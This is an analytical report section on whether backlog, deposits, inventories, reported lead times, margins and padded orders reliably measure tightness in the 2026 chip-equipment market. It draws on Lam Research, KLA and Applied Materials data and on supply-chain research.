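| June 2026 | 2.43 | 6.72 | 36% |

Lam Research's deferred revenue, which includes customer down payments, fell 9% over the year to June 2026, while its quarterly revenue rose 30%. This suggests that down payments are not a reliable measure of scarcity, since the decline would otherwise mean that Lam's tools became easier to get during the strongest equipment boom in years.

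Some evidence suggests that the latest rise reflects buyers' concern about future supply. Chief executive Tim Archer said on the July call that customers were working with Lam Research to secure equipment orders for new clean-room space as it opened. A chipmaker has little reason to pay early for a tool it could order at any time, so a down payment suggests that it values its place in the queue. But the rise is small, at 3% of the quarter's revenue. Lam Research does not publish the percentage of an order that customers pay up front. If the whole increase were down payments, it would represent about $1.1 billion of orders at a rate of 20%, or $2.1 billion at 10%.

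Changes in down payments may also reflect credit terms. A supplier with plenty of tools may still ask a new or financially weak customer to pay in advance, while letting an established customer pay after delivery. China's share of Lam Research's revenue fell from 43% in the September 2025 quarter to 34% in the March 2026 quarter, and deferred revenue also fell. If young Chinese chipmakers had been paying in advance more often than other customers, a smaller share of sales to them would have reduced deferred revenue. This explanation fits the earlier fall better than the June-quarter increase, because down payments rose that quarter while revenue from domestic Chinese customers declined again.

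Lam Research's customers as a whole were not paying sooner in the June quarter. Its receivables, the invoices that customers had yet to pay, grew by $1.2 billion, and the average time to collect payment lengthened from 64 days to 72. A supplier that could dictate terms to its customers might be expected to collect faster. However, the average also rises if a supplier ships more of its tools in the last weeks of a quarter, which is likely when output is growing quickly.

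Tools awaiting acceptance probably explain little of the June increase, because Lam Research leaves its Japanese shipments out of deferred revenue. They do affect the comparison with September 2025, because expected revenue from these shipments rose from $131 million that month to $490 million in June 2026. Adding that revenue to deferred revenue gives $2.90 billion in September and $2.92 billion in June, so the total barely changed even though deferred revenue alone fell. The total still doesn't measure scarcity, since a tool that has reached a Japanese fab is no longer in short supply for its buyer. Outside Japan, deferred revenue can include delivered tools that Lam Research has invoiced but cannot yet record as sales.

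The net change in deferred revenue is also much smaller than the additions and deductions behind it. During the September 2025 quarter, Lam Research recognised $997 million of the deferred revenue it had held in June, 37% of the balance. The balance still rose by $88 million, so the company must have added about $1.08 billion of new deferred revenue. If customers had made the same payments but Lam Research had finished another $200 million of work, the balance would have fallen. Faster deliveries can therefore reduce deferred revenue while demand stays the same.

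Part of the balance has no clear connection with queues for tools. In September 2025, Lam Research expected to earn $582 million of it, or 21%, more than a year later. Yet it classified that money as a current liability because customers could demand the goods or services at any time. The delay therefore seems to depend on when customers want what they have paid for, not on when Lam Research can supply it.

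### Inventories and purchase commitments

Suppliers have to buy parts before they can ship more tools, so their purchases can reveal plans that don't appear in their order figures. Lam Research's inventory rose 7% to $4.3 billion in the June 2026 quarter, and Bettinger said the company was building stock to meet growing demand. Revenue rose 22% in the next quarter to $8.22 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026).

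The inventory figure was less informative over a longer period. It rose by $181 million between September 2025 and June 2026, but tools already shipped to Japan may account for nearly all of the increase. Lam Research carries those tools at cost, and its cost of sales was about half of revenue, so the $359 million rise in expected revenue from Japan would have added about $178 million to inventory. By that estimate, the rest of the inventory barely changed while quarterly revenue grew by 26%.

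Inventory turns, a year's cost of sales divided by the stock on hand, reached 3.0 in June, their highest level in almost five years. At that rate, stock covers about four months of output. Turns can rise because planning has improved, or because parts are so scarce that the factory uses them as soon as they arrive. Growing inventory is equally ambiguous, as the rise in half-built tools at Applied Materials showed.

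Purchase commitments avoid some of these problems because they cover parts that have not yet arrived. KLA's commitments grew steadily from $2.38 billion in March 2025 to $2.75 billion in December, then jumped 76% to $4.83 billion in March 2026. Its revenue then rose from $3.42 billion in the March quarter to $4.14 billion in the September quarter (KLA, 2026). The forecast for the December quarter is $4.7 billion, 38% above the March quarter.

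KLA's customer deposits gave the opposite signal from its purchase commitments. Deposits fell from $636 million in June 2025 to $363 million in December, and in March 2026 they were still 22% lower than a year earlier, just before growth accelerated. The two measures had also diverged in 2022 and 2023, when commitments fell from $3.8 billion in September 2022 to $2.9 billion in March 2023 while deposits rose to a peak of $769 million in June 2023. They can diverge because KLA buys parts based on its plans for all its customers, but only a minority of customers pay in advance.

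KLA could have raised its commitments by 76% while planning a smaller increase in output, because commitments roughly equal purchases per quarter multiplied by how many quarters ahead the company orders. If KLA had been buying $1 billion of parts a quarter and ordering 2.75 quarters ahead, its commitments would have been $2.75 billion. Buying 20% more and ordering four quarters ahead would raise them to $4.8 billion. Most of that increase would come from ordering earlier, which a supplier might do because its own vendors had lengthened their delivery times. Rising purchase commitments can therefore be a sign of expected growth, scarce parts, or both.

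### How well backlog predicts

The economist Victor Zarnowitz studied unfilled orders in US manufacturing in *Unfilled Orders, Price Changes, and Business Fluctuations* (1962) and at greater length in *Orders, Production, and Investment* (1973). He found that in industries that build to order, new orders fluctuate more than output, and backlog absorbs the difference. Manufacturers respond to a surge in orders partly by making customers wait and partly by raising prices. When orders weaken, they keep their factories busy by working through the backlog.

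A backlog can buffer production against uneven orders. Suppose a toolmaker has a backlog of 200 and can ship 100 a quarter. If it receives quarterly orders of 140, 140, 60 and 60, its backlog rises to 280 and returns to 200 by the end of the year, while shipments stay at 100 a quarter. A factory built for the peak would be largely idle in the second half. A growing backlog can therefore be the planned result of running a plant steadily while buyers wait longer. Zarnowitz's work supports using backlog to predict shipments in such industries, but it also means that a forecaster should compare a supplier's backlog with its usual level.

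In *Does the Stock Market Fully Appreciate the Implications of Leading Indicators for Future Earnings?* (2003), Shivaram Rajgopal, Terry Shevlin and Mohan Venkatachalam examined whether backlog predicts profits and whether investors interpret it correctly. They studied US companies that disclosed order backlogs in the 1980s and 1990s. Backlog helped predict the next year's earnings, even after they accounted for current earnings, but investors seemed to overestimate how much it predicted. Buying shares in the tenth of companies with the lowest backlogs and shorting the tenth with the highest produced significant abnormal returns. Analysts gave backlog about the right weight in their earnings forecasts, so they did not appear to be the source of investors' error.

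That result covers many industries and does not directly address shortages, but the same caution applies to toolmakers, whose investors can easily treat a large order book as more certain than it is. Suppliers profit from backlog only when they deliver, so a supplier that cannot get parts may have a record backlog and disappointing earnings in the same year.

There is less reason to expect deferred revenue to predict anything, and Lam Research's recent history offers little evidence that it does. The table compares the change in year-end deferred profit, which is deferred revenue minus related costs, with revenue growth over the following year. The balances come from the filings database edgar.tools, and most of the revenue figures come from Lam Research's *Revenue* (2025).

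| Year ending in June | Deferred profit, $ billion | Change from a year earlier | Revenue growth in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.70 | +8% | −14% |
| 2024 | 1.42 | −16% | +24% |
| 2025 | 2.57 | +81% | +26% |

Lam Research's deferred revenue balance moved in the same direction as the next year's revenue in only one of three years. It rose before a decline in revenue and fell 16% before a strong recovery, with growth about the same as that which followed an 81% increase in the balance. Three observations cannot rule out a relationship, but a forecast of Lam's shipments based on deferred revenue would have been wrong about the direction in both 2023 and 2024.

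## Delivery times and tool prices

Backlog and down payments show how much work a supplier has taken on, but a chipmaker planning a production line needs to know when a tool will arrive and what it will cost. Delivery times and prices are the most direct signs of tightness, because the definition of tightness refers to both, but they are among the hardest figures to obtain. The evidence for 2026 comes mainly from unnamed sources cited in the Asian press and, less directly, from toolmakers' profit margins.

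### How suppliers respond to excess demand

Suppose chipmakers want 130 etchers a quarter at $5 million each, and the supplier can make only 100. If it accepts every order at that price, the wait grows by almost a month each quarter. If it raises the price until chipmakers want only 100, the wait stays the same. It can also keep both the price and the wait the same by serving its most valued customers first and letting smaller chipmakers go without.

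Rationing by customer is the hardest response to detect because favoured customers still see normal prices and delivery times. In *半导体设备交期翻倍，一石激起千层浪*, a Chinese analysis of the longer waits, 俊熹 (2026) argues that rich chipmakers able to reserve tools early gained an advantage in 2026 while second-tier companies lost out. One customer's delivery time can therefore be a poor guide to another's.

### Quoted, achieved and normal lead times

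A quoted lead time is the delivery time a supplier offers on an order placed today. An achieved lead time is the time between order and delivery for a tool that has just arrived. The normal build time is how long the supplier needs to assemble and test a tool when it has the parts and no other orders are waiting.

Quoted and actual lead times can differ widely when demand changes. In the earlier example, a supplier shipped 100 tools a quarter and started with a backlog of 200. Orders were 150 a quarter for a year, then 100 for two quarters and 80 for two more.

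| End of quarter | Quoted lead time | Achieved lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 6 | 12 months | 10 months |
| 8 | 10.8 months | 12 months |

After a year of strong orders, a supplier might quote new customers a delivery time of twelve months, while the tools now leaving its factory took only eight. Achieved delivery times peak later, after quotes have started to fall. Quoted times are therefore the better early sign of tightness, and forecasters should be wary of any report that doesn't specify whether its delivery times are quoted or achieved.

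Quoted lead times are an imperfect measure because suppliers can miss them. 俊熹 cites Korean press reports of an inspection-tool maker that received a Samsung contract worth over 10 billion won but had to postpone delivery by three months because parts were late. Achieved lead times can overstate how long a supplier needs. If a chipmaker orders a tool eighteen months before its fab opens and asks for delivery at the opening, the achieved lead time is eighteen months even if the supplier could have delivered in six.

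### From backlog to waiting time

An outsider without a quote can estimate one from the queue relation, which divides a supplier's backlog by its shipment rate. The relation gives the right answer only under several assumptions:

- The supplier fills orders in the sequence in which they arrived. If it moves a large customer forward, everyone behind that customer waits longer.
- Nobody cancels. Cancellations shorten the wait for the remaining buyers.
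- Every buyer wants delivery as soon as possible. Orders for later dates swell the backlog without delaying a buyer who needs a tool sooner.
- The backlog consists of one kind of tool, or of tools that the same workers and assembly lines can build.
- Shipments stay constant.

The last assumption is badly wrong in a boom. More generally, a new order arrives once shipments from now on add up to today's backlog. The difference can matter a lot, as Applied Materials plans to be able to double its quarterly output of systems by 2028. In an invented example, a supplier ships 100 tools a quarter, has a backlog of 400 and doubles its output over six quarters by growing 12.2% a quarter.

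| Quarter from now | Total shipped, constant output | Total shipped, growing output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 112 |
| 2 | 200 | 238 |
| 3 | 300 | 380 |
| 4 | 400 | 538 |

A tool ordered today arrives after 12 months if output stays constant and after 9.4 months if output grows. Growth shortens the wait more when the queue is longer. With a backlog of 800, the wait is 24 months at today's rate but only about 16 if the expansion goes to plan and output then stays at 200 a quarter.

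This correction applies to waits that an outsider calculates from backlog. A supplier's quoted delivery dates should already account for its planned expansion, so applying the correction to them would count the expansion twice. If the expansion runs late, for instance because parts do not arrive, the real wait will be closer to the simple estimate.

### Delivery times reported in 2026

In July, the Korean technology newspaper ETNews published the most widely repeated figure, citing unnamed industry sources who said that waits for major tools from Applied Materials, ASML, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA had grown to 1.5 to 2 times their former length. A tool that used to arrive six months after the purchase order now took about a year. Deep News' *Lead Times for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Double as Orders Surge* gives a detailed English version without naming the newspaper,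 while 金融界's *消息称五大半导体制造设备供应商主要产品交付周期已延长50~100%* (2026) credits ETNews. The Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES published a similar account days later. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools*, put waits at up to twice their previous level.

In August, the reported maximum rose to 24 months. Rißka's *Fabrikausrüstung*, an article on the German site ComputerBase, applied that figure to some machines and special accessories. It relied on ETNews and a Chinese social media post that gave 18 to 24 months for front-end tools, which process wafers. TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown from the Chinese trade site ijiwei: 12 to 24 months for front-end and memory tools in general, 12 months for ordinary etch and deposition tools, and up to 24 months for imported radio-frequency power supplies, the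 components of etch and deposition tools that power the plasma.

In November, 권 (2026) wrote in the ETNews article *반도체 장비, 3년뒤 계약까지 줄섰다* that delivery normally takes three to six months from the purchase order, but that waits had more than doubled and exceeded two years for some items.

| Month | Source | Equipment | Reported wait | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | ETNews, via Deep News | Major tools from the five largest suppliers | 1.5 to 2 times as long; from six months to about a year | Unnamed industry sources |
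| July | ETNews, via Deep News | Some tools from Korean company A, which supplies TSMC and Micron | From 3–4 months to 6–8 | Unnamed sources |
| July | ETNews, via Deep News | Packaging and test tools from Korean company B | 1.5 times as long; over a year for some | The company, without being named |
| August | ijiwei, via TrendForce | Front-end and memory tools in general | 12–24 months | No named supplier |
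| August | ijiwei, via TrendForce | Ordinary etch and deposition tools | Doubled to 12 months | No named supplier |
| August | ijiwei, via TrendForce | High-end packaging and test tools | Over 18 months | No named supplier |
| August | ijiwei, via TrendForce | Imported radio-frequency power supplies | Up to 24 months | No named supplier |
| August | Chinese post, via Rißka | Front-end tools | 18–24 months | No named supplier |
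| November | 권 | Chip tools in general | More than doubled; over two years for some items | Unnamed industry sources |

None of the five large suppliers confirmed these figures in the reports. ASML came closest when its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that customers had already reserved nearly all of its 2027 capacity for standard EUV scanners, according to TrendForce. A chipmaker ordering one in the summer of 2026 would probably have had to wait until 2028. This supports the view that lithography tools are in short supply, but it is of little help in judging the supply of etchers.

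For etch and deposition tools, the best-supported estimate is a wait of about a year, which both ETNews and ijiwei report. The 24-month figure deserves less weight. Both accounts published in August give it as the top of a range for front-end tools, but neither names a front-end tool that takes that long. The only specific item with a 24-month wait is a component, and 권 does not say which items take over two years.

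俊熹 estimates that a fab takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a chipmaker that orders tools when construction starts can still get them on time if delivery takes a year. A twelve-month wait mainly hurts companies that want to fill space in existing fabs, whereas a wait of more than two years would delay new fabs as well.

The queue relation offers a rough check on the Korean figures. By the end of June, the backlog of South Korea's main toolmakers had probably doubled in six months, according to Korean press reports cited in 东方财富网's *受益三星、SK海力士扩产 韩国多家半导体设备商积压订单翻番* (2026). If their shipments had not grown, the wait would have doubled too. Worldwide equipment sales in the second quarter were 23% higher than a year earlier, as 박 (2026), in *한국 반도체 장비 매출 1년 새 54% 급증*, reported from SEMI's statistics. If Korean toolmakers' shipments had grown by the same amount, the calculation would be:

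2 ÷ 1.23 = 1.6 times the former wait

Both results fall within the range that ETNews reported, though early orders can double a backlog without delaying any deliveries. If waits doubled while shipments rose 23%, the five large suppliers' combined backlog would be about 2.5 times as large as before. The next annual figures from ASML and Applied Materials could show whether their backlogs grew by close to that much.

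### Why press reports are a poor substitute for a regular series

No organisation appears to publish regular lead times for individual types of tool. SEMI says its main equipment data products contain forecasts, monthly benchmark figures and cycle indicators, but it lists no series on delivery times.

SEMI's yearly supply-chain survey, presented with the consulting firm McKinsey, is the closest public substitute. SEMI (2025) asked companies for their current and normal equipment lead times, in bands about ten weeks wide. Most answers were 31 weeks or longer. About 51% of respondents said lead times had increased since the previous quarter, compared with 26% in the 2024 survey.

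The survey suggests that waits were already growing in spring 2025, more than a year before the ETNews report, but it is too small and too slow to track a shortage. Only 37 to 39 companies answered the equipment questions, so the 51% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points even if the sample was random. SEMI collected the answers in March and April and presented them in September. The overall equipment figure doesn't separate etchers from other machines, and the share of companies reporting an increase doesn't measure how large the increase was.

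Commercial secrecy probably explains why no better series exists. Suppliers quote different dates to different customers, and a published average would help rivals win orders from buyers unwilling to wait. Five companies hold about 70% of the market, so an average for one type of tool could reveal a single company's position. SEMI also depends on voluntary reporting, and it has already ended its book-to-bill ratio because the reports had become too incomplete.

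Press reports tend to overstate waits because journalists and their sources notice the worst cases. Suppose nine types of tool take nine months each and a tenth takes 24. A headline reporting waits of "up to 24 months" would be accurate, but the average would be 10.5 months. Sources may also have an interest in reports of long waits. A toolmaker benefits if customers fear delays and order early. ijiwei used the long waits to argue that Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC and Piotech could win customers, because it said they could deliver in nine to ten months.

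Deep News, 金融界, TrendForce and Rißka all carried the same ETNews figures, so their four articles count as one source on the large suppliers. ETNews reported that waits were 1.5 to 2 times as long as before. TrendForce wrote that they had stretched "by 1.5 to 2 times", which taken literally means 2.5 to 3 times as long. Deep News gave the range correctly but then said that the wait had doubled, which is true only at the top of the range.

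The starting point is often just as uncertain. In April 2022, DIGITIMES reported that waits had risen to more than 18 months from six months in mid-2021. But TheElec, a Korean trade publication, had found waits of 13 to 24 months for many tools in July 2021, according to *The delivery time of ASML ArF equipment has been extended*. The two reports may have covered different tools, but a forecaster who combined them would get the size and timing of the increase wrong.

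TheElec's list is nevertheless a good model for a regular series, because it gave separate delivery times for particular suppliers and tools, such as 24 months for one class of ASML scanner and 14 months for KLA's machines that measure the alignment of layers. A monthly survey that asked the same buyers the same questions would be far more useful than occasional reports of the longest wait.

### Prices and profit margins

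Tool prices could help check these reports, but suppliers rarely disclose them. One buyer, TSMC, raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. 俊熹 attributes part of the increase to higher tool prices but does not estimate how much.

Outsiders can also look at gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making and servicing products. Applied Materials' margin was 50.6% in the quarter to October 2026, up 2.5 percentage points in a year. Ehsan links the rise to the pricing power that a shortage gives toolmakers. Lam Research's margin rose from 49.9% in the March quarter to 52% in the June quarter, its highest in 20 years.

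If costs per tool and the mix of products stay the same, the change in margin shows how far prices rose:

price increase = (1 − old margin) ÷ (1 − new margin) − 1

For Applied Materials, this gives a price increase of 0.519 ÷ 0.494 − 1, or 5.1% over the year, and for Lam Research, 4.4% in one quarter. If costs also rose, prices must have risen by more to produce the same margins. If costs per tool fell, or sales shifted towards more profitable products, the true price increase was smaller.

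A shift in sales toward new tools explains a substantial part of the rise in Applied Materials' gross margin. New tools rose from 72% of its revenue to 77% over the year, according to figures in Ehsan's article. In the July quarter, tools earned a gross margin of 55.4% and services 35.6% (Applied Materials, 2026). If the rest of the business earned about the same margin as services, the shift would add about one percentage point to the overall margin. The remaining 1.5 points would correspond to a price increase of about 3%.

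The comparison with a year earlier also makes the latest improvement in Applied Materials' margin look more sudden than it was, which could overstate how quickly its pricing power was increasing. The margin rose only from 50.4% in the July quarter to 50.6% in the October quarter, but its gain over a year earlier grew from 1.5 points to 2.5. Most of that increase came from the comparison with a weak quarter in 2025, when the margin was 48.1%.

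Greater scale can raise margins too, because a factory's fixed costs are spread over more tools. Lam Research's revenue grew 15% in the June quarter. As an illustration, if fixed production costs had been 10% of revenue beforehand, that growth would have reduced them to 8.7% and added 1.3 points to the margin. According to StatementDog's transcript, Lam attributed its margin to pricing, operating efficiency, scale and a favourable product mix, but did not say how much each contributed. It forecast the same 52% margin for the following quarter, even though it expected revenue to grow by more than 20%.

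Applied Materials' pricing policy also predates the reported shortage. The company said in August 2026 that it had introduced value-based pricing three years earlier and now charged more for both new and existing products. By then, its gross margin had risen year on year for 13 straight quarters, starting in mid-2023. Lam Research's revenue fell 14% in the year to June 2024, so a general shortage of tools is unlikely to explain why Applied's margin began rising. Scarcity may have made later price increases easier to impose, since customers have less room to bargain when every supplier is busy.

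The margins are therefore consistent with a tight market, but also with a well-managed company selling more tools. They suggest price increases of a few per cent, while reported waits grew by 50% to 100%. If both figures are roughly right, toolmakers have responded to excess demand mainly by making customers wait. That would be sensible for suppliers that depend on repeat orders from a few large chipmakers.

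Expedite fees, which buyers pay for faster delivery, would be a more direct measure of scarcity, but a supplier at full capacity may refuse them. 권 (2026), in *반도체 장비 부품 납기 2배로…최대 40개월도 걸려*, describes a Korean maker of laser tools that was willing to pay extra to get a Japanese component sooner. The supplier said it lacked the capacity to deliver faster. The absence of such fees is therefore weak evidence that supply is adequate.

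Margins also lag behind the market. If a supplier fixes the price when it accepts an order and delivers six to twelve months later, its margin in October 2026 reflects prices agreed between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. Any price increases that toolmakers made after delivery times lengthened in the summer of 2026 would appear mainly in their 2027 results.

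## Duplicate, early and inflated orders

When waits for tools grow longer, a chipmaker that fears a late delivery can order sooner than usual or ask for more tools than it expects to use. Either choice raises the supplier's bookings and backlog, so a forecaster who counts every order as extra need will overestimate both the shortage and later chip output.

Suppose a chipmaker usually orders ten etchers a quarter from one supplier and this quarter orders 15. The extra five have four possible explanations.

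| Explanation | Why the chipmaker orders five more | Extra tools it finally buys | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real extra need | It is equipping a larger fab | Five | The supplier delivers them |
| Early orders | It wants a place in the queue for next year's tools | None | Its orders fall in a later quarter |
| Padding | It expects the supplier to deliver only part of each order | None | It cancels or postpones whatever it does not need |
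| Duplicates | It has ordered the same five from a rival and will keep whichever come first | None | It cancels one of the two orders |

The supplier's bookings for the quarter are identical in all four cases. Duplicate orders also inflate the total when several suppliers' backlogs are added up, because two companies then report the same need.

### Why duplicate orders are rare for tools

In other industries, duplicate orders can cause large errors. *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (2005) responds to a $2.2 billion inventory write-off by Cisco, a network-equipment maker. It models a manufacturer with two distributors. If both are out of stock, a customer orders from each, then cancels one order when the other is filled. A manufacturer that doesn't know about the duplicates overestimates demand, but it also overestimates how readily customers cancel.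 It may therefore build too little capacity at first, although under stable demand it eventually builds too much.

A chipmaker has less to gain from placing duplicate orders with different suppliers. Before a fab can use a new machine in production, engineers must qualify it by showing that it performs a particular process step to specification. An etcher from a second supplier would have to pass the same tests, and the chipmaker might have to adjust the rest of the process to suit it. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) describes a large chipmaker that required every machine of a given type to be identical and bought each type from a single supplier.

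That protection is incomplete because a chipmaker may fund several suppliers while a tool is still in development, and some chipmakers qualify two suppliers for the same step. Relying on one supplier also does not prevent early or inflated orders. It may even encourage them, because a chipmaker that loses its place in the queue has no other supplier to turn to.

### How early orders lengthen the queue

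Early ordering can feed on itself:

1. A supplier's quoted wait rises from two quarters to three, for instance because several large fabs need tools at once.
2. Chipmakers that need tools on a fixed date must now order three quarters ahead instead of two.
3. The supplier receives these early orders on top of its normal ones, so its backlog grows.
4. It calculates a new quote from the larger backlog, and chipmakers respond to the longer wait by ordering earlier still.

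How far this goes depends on how many buyers react. Suppose need and shipments are both 100 tools a quarter, and the buyers of a share *s* of those tools respond to any added wait by ordering that much earlier. Then:

total increase in the wait = first increase ÷ (1 − s)

If *s* is 0.5, an initial increase of one quarter grows to two quarters. As *s* approaches 1, the increase grows without limit. The feedback is weaker if the supplier schedules tools by the date each buyer wants them, because early orders then fill distant slots and leave nearer ones free.

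Early orders can produce all the signs of a boom even when chipmakers' need for tools has not changed. In the example below, chipmakers need 100 tools every quarter. Over a year, they gradually move from ordering two quarters ahead to four quarters ahead, and later they move back.

| Quarter | Tools needed | Orders | Shipments | Closing backlog | Book-to-bill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.0 |
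| 1 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 250 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 300 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 350 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 400 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 350 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 300 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

Orders over the nine quarters add up to 900, exactly the number of tools needed, and every tool arrives on the date its buyer wants it. Yet the backlog doubles in the first year, just as it did when need really rose. The later slump in orders is equally misleading. The size of the bulge follows a simple rule:

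one-time extra orders = quarters by which buyers order earlier × tools needed per quarter

Here that is 2 × 100, or 200 tools.

In July 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers, were considering ordering tools earlier because delivery times had grown longer, Chen reported. South Korea bought $25.75 billion of chip equipment in 2025. If its chipmakers had placed all those orders six months earlier, suppliers' order books would have grown by a one-time total of about $13 billion, almost a tenth of that year's world sales, even though the chipmakers needed no additional tools.

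### The theory of inflated orders

Orders often fluctuate more than final sales, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) shows that rational buyers can produce this effect, which some earlier research had blamed on buyers' mistakes.

In a simple model, a shop orders exactly what it sold in the previous period if four conditions hold: it doesn't use past sales to forecast, it can always get supplies after a fixed delay, it pays no fixed cost per order, and it faces a constant price. Its orders then vary no more than its sales. Dropping any one of these conditions makes orders more variable. The two departures that matter most here are using past sales to forecast and having limited supply.

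When a rise in sales tends to persist, a shop that uses past sales to forecast orders more than it has just sold. It replaces those goods and also adds stock for the higher sales it expects while it waits for delivery. In the model:

order = latest sales + m × (latest sales − previous sales)

m = r × (1 − r^(L+1)) ÷ (1 − r)

A longer delivery time makes orders react more strongly to the same change in sales. Suppose 80% of a change in sales carries over to the next period, and sales rise from 100 to 110. A shop then orders about 130 if delivery takes two periods and about 137 if it takes four.

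These numbers do not apply to tools, because a chipmaker adds machines that last for years instead of replacing goods it has sold. The effect probably runs in the same direction, though, since a longer wait for tools forces a chipmaker to forecast chip demand further ahead.

Limited supply leads to what Lee and colleagues call the rationing game. Suppose a supplier has 100 tools and two chipmakers need 60 each. If both order 60 and the supplier divides its output in proportion to orders, each gets 50. One chipmaker can get all 60 by ordering 90, which leaves its rival with 40. If the rival also orders 90, each gets 50 again, but the order book now totals 180 tools when the chipmakers need only 120.

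The formal model has several identical buyers who order once, before anyone knows how much the supplier will produce. A buyer loses sales if it receives too few units and is left with unwanted stock if it receives too many. In equilibrium, where no buyer could do better by changing its order alone, each orders at least as much as it would with unlimited supply. It orders strictly more if the distributions of supply and demand have no gaps. Buyers limit this padding because supply may turn out to be plentiful, in which case they would receive everything they ordered.

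Several of these assumptions fit the tool market poorly. Toolmakers have a few customers of very different sizes, deal with them for decades and do not have to allocate output in proportion to orders. If a supplier allocates tools by past purchases, as General Motors did with scarce cars, a larger order does not get the buyer more tools. On the other hand, the model does not let buyers cancel. Lee and colleagues argue that generous cancellation terms encourage buyers to inflate their orders, so buyers with such terms may do so more than the model implies.

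*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (2019) provides direct evidence of the game from retailing, following 3,251 products over 1,370 days in a supply chain with 73 stores. When the supplier ran short, stores rushed to build up their own stocks, which raised measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. That effect is fairly small, and a store can stockpile ordinary goods far more easily than a chipmaker can stockpile etchers. *Bullwhip and reverse bullwhip effects under the rationing game* (Rong, Snyder and Shen, 2017) shows that disruption at the supplier can instead make swings in orders shrink towards the supplier.

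### How one toolmaker treated uncertain orders

Two studies used records from the chip-equipment industry to track soft orders, which are forecasts for particular tools that a chipmaker shares with its supplier before committing to buy.

Cohen, Ho and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, studied a major chipmaker and one of its largest toolmakers for 18 months from January 1999. Every quarter the chipmaker forecast its needs for the next seven quarters. Of the 143 soft orders in the sample, the chipmaker cancelled 43 and changed the delivery dates of another 76. Only 24, or 17%, became purchases on the date first requested.

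The toolmaker could not simply wait for firm orders. It typically needed three to five months to build a tool, while customers pressed for delivery within three. If it started early, it risked spending money on a tool that the chipmaker would cancel, or finishing before the chipmaker wanted delivery. If it started late, it risked missing the date. Cohen and colleagues express its expected cost as:

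expected cost = p × c × months of work before cancellation + (1 − p) × (h × months early + g × months late)

Here *p* is the probability of cancellation, *c* the monthly cost of work on a tool that is later cancelled, *h* the monthly cost of holding a finished tool and *g* the monthly cost of being late. The researchers assumed that the toolmaker chose its starting dates to minimise this cost. They estimated the values of *c*, *h* and *g* that best explained its behaviour from the finishing dates of the 100 completed orders.

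The toolmaker's estimated costs were 2.1 for cancelled work and 3.0 for holding a finished tool, relative to 1 for delay. At the observed 30% cancellation rate, starting a month too early would cost it about 2.7 on average (0.3 × 2.1 + 0.7 × 3.0), while starting a month too late would cost only 0.7 (0.7 × 1). The toolmaker therefore had good reason to distrust soft orders and start late, even though a late tool could cost the chipmaker far more than storage would have cost the toolmaker.

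The resulting delays were short, averaging a little under 0.4 months (about 12 days) in the model. Doubling the toolmaker's cost of delay, or halving both of its other costs, would have cut that average by only 0.15 months. But the chipmaker was the toolmaker's largest customer and had priority in its production schedule, so smaller buyers may have waited longer. The estimates are also indirect, because the toolmaker had kept no record of when it started work on each tool.

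### How suppliers and buyers retaliated

Terwiesch and colleagues used a much larger sample of 3,031 orders that one of the world's largest chipmakers placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53.2% of its soft orders became firm. The chipmaker also moved delivery dates often, by a total of 3.8 months per order on average, counting moves both earlier and later.

Padding cost this buyer almost nothing directly, while a shortage could be very expensive. Industry observers estimate that a one-hour delay in adding fab capacity costs more than $100,000. At that rate, 14 hours of delay cost as much as the average tool in the sample, about $1.4 million.

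The researchers first modelled whether each soft order became firm, then how long delivery took after the firm order. The second step allowed for the tool's price, the type of fab, the delivery time requested and delays to the supplier's previous order. They found suppliers delivered later to buyers that had been unreliable. For each month the chipmaker had moved an order's date, delivery took about a quarter of a month longer.

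Recent cancellations had a larger effect, especially in an upturn, which the researchers defined as a SEMI book-to-bill ratio above 1.

| Share of soft orders cancelled in the previous three months | Estimated delay in a downturn | Estimated delay in an upturn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.6 days | 19.5 days |
| 45% | 14.1 days | 91.2 days |
| Added delay per percentage point | 0.14 days | 1.59 days |

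Busy suppliers can give a production slot to a more reliable customer, which probably explains the difference. An unreliable buyer's wait in a boom may therefore be partly due to its own record, which makes the wait weaker evidence of how scarce the tool is for others.

The chipmaker also retaliated by later cancelling more of its soft orders with suppliers that had delivered late. The researchers interpret this as a sign that it had deliberately padded those orders. They report that one week of lateness raised the likelihood of cancellation by 19 percentage points, but that figure looks too high because it appears to come from reading a coefficient of 0.19 directly as a probability. In this kind of model, that coefficient means 21% higher odds of cancellation, which would raise a probability of 47% to about 52%.

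Terwiesch and colleagues describe the pattern as tit for tat. Late deliveries lead buyers to inflate their forecasts, which leads to later deliveries, so a shortage can distort the forecasts that suppliers need to end it. The data cannot fully prove that each side was punishing the other, because a technically difficult tool might cause both late deliveries and changes of plan. The sample also runs from the dot-com boom into the 2001 slump, when chipmakers had real reasons to cancel orders.

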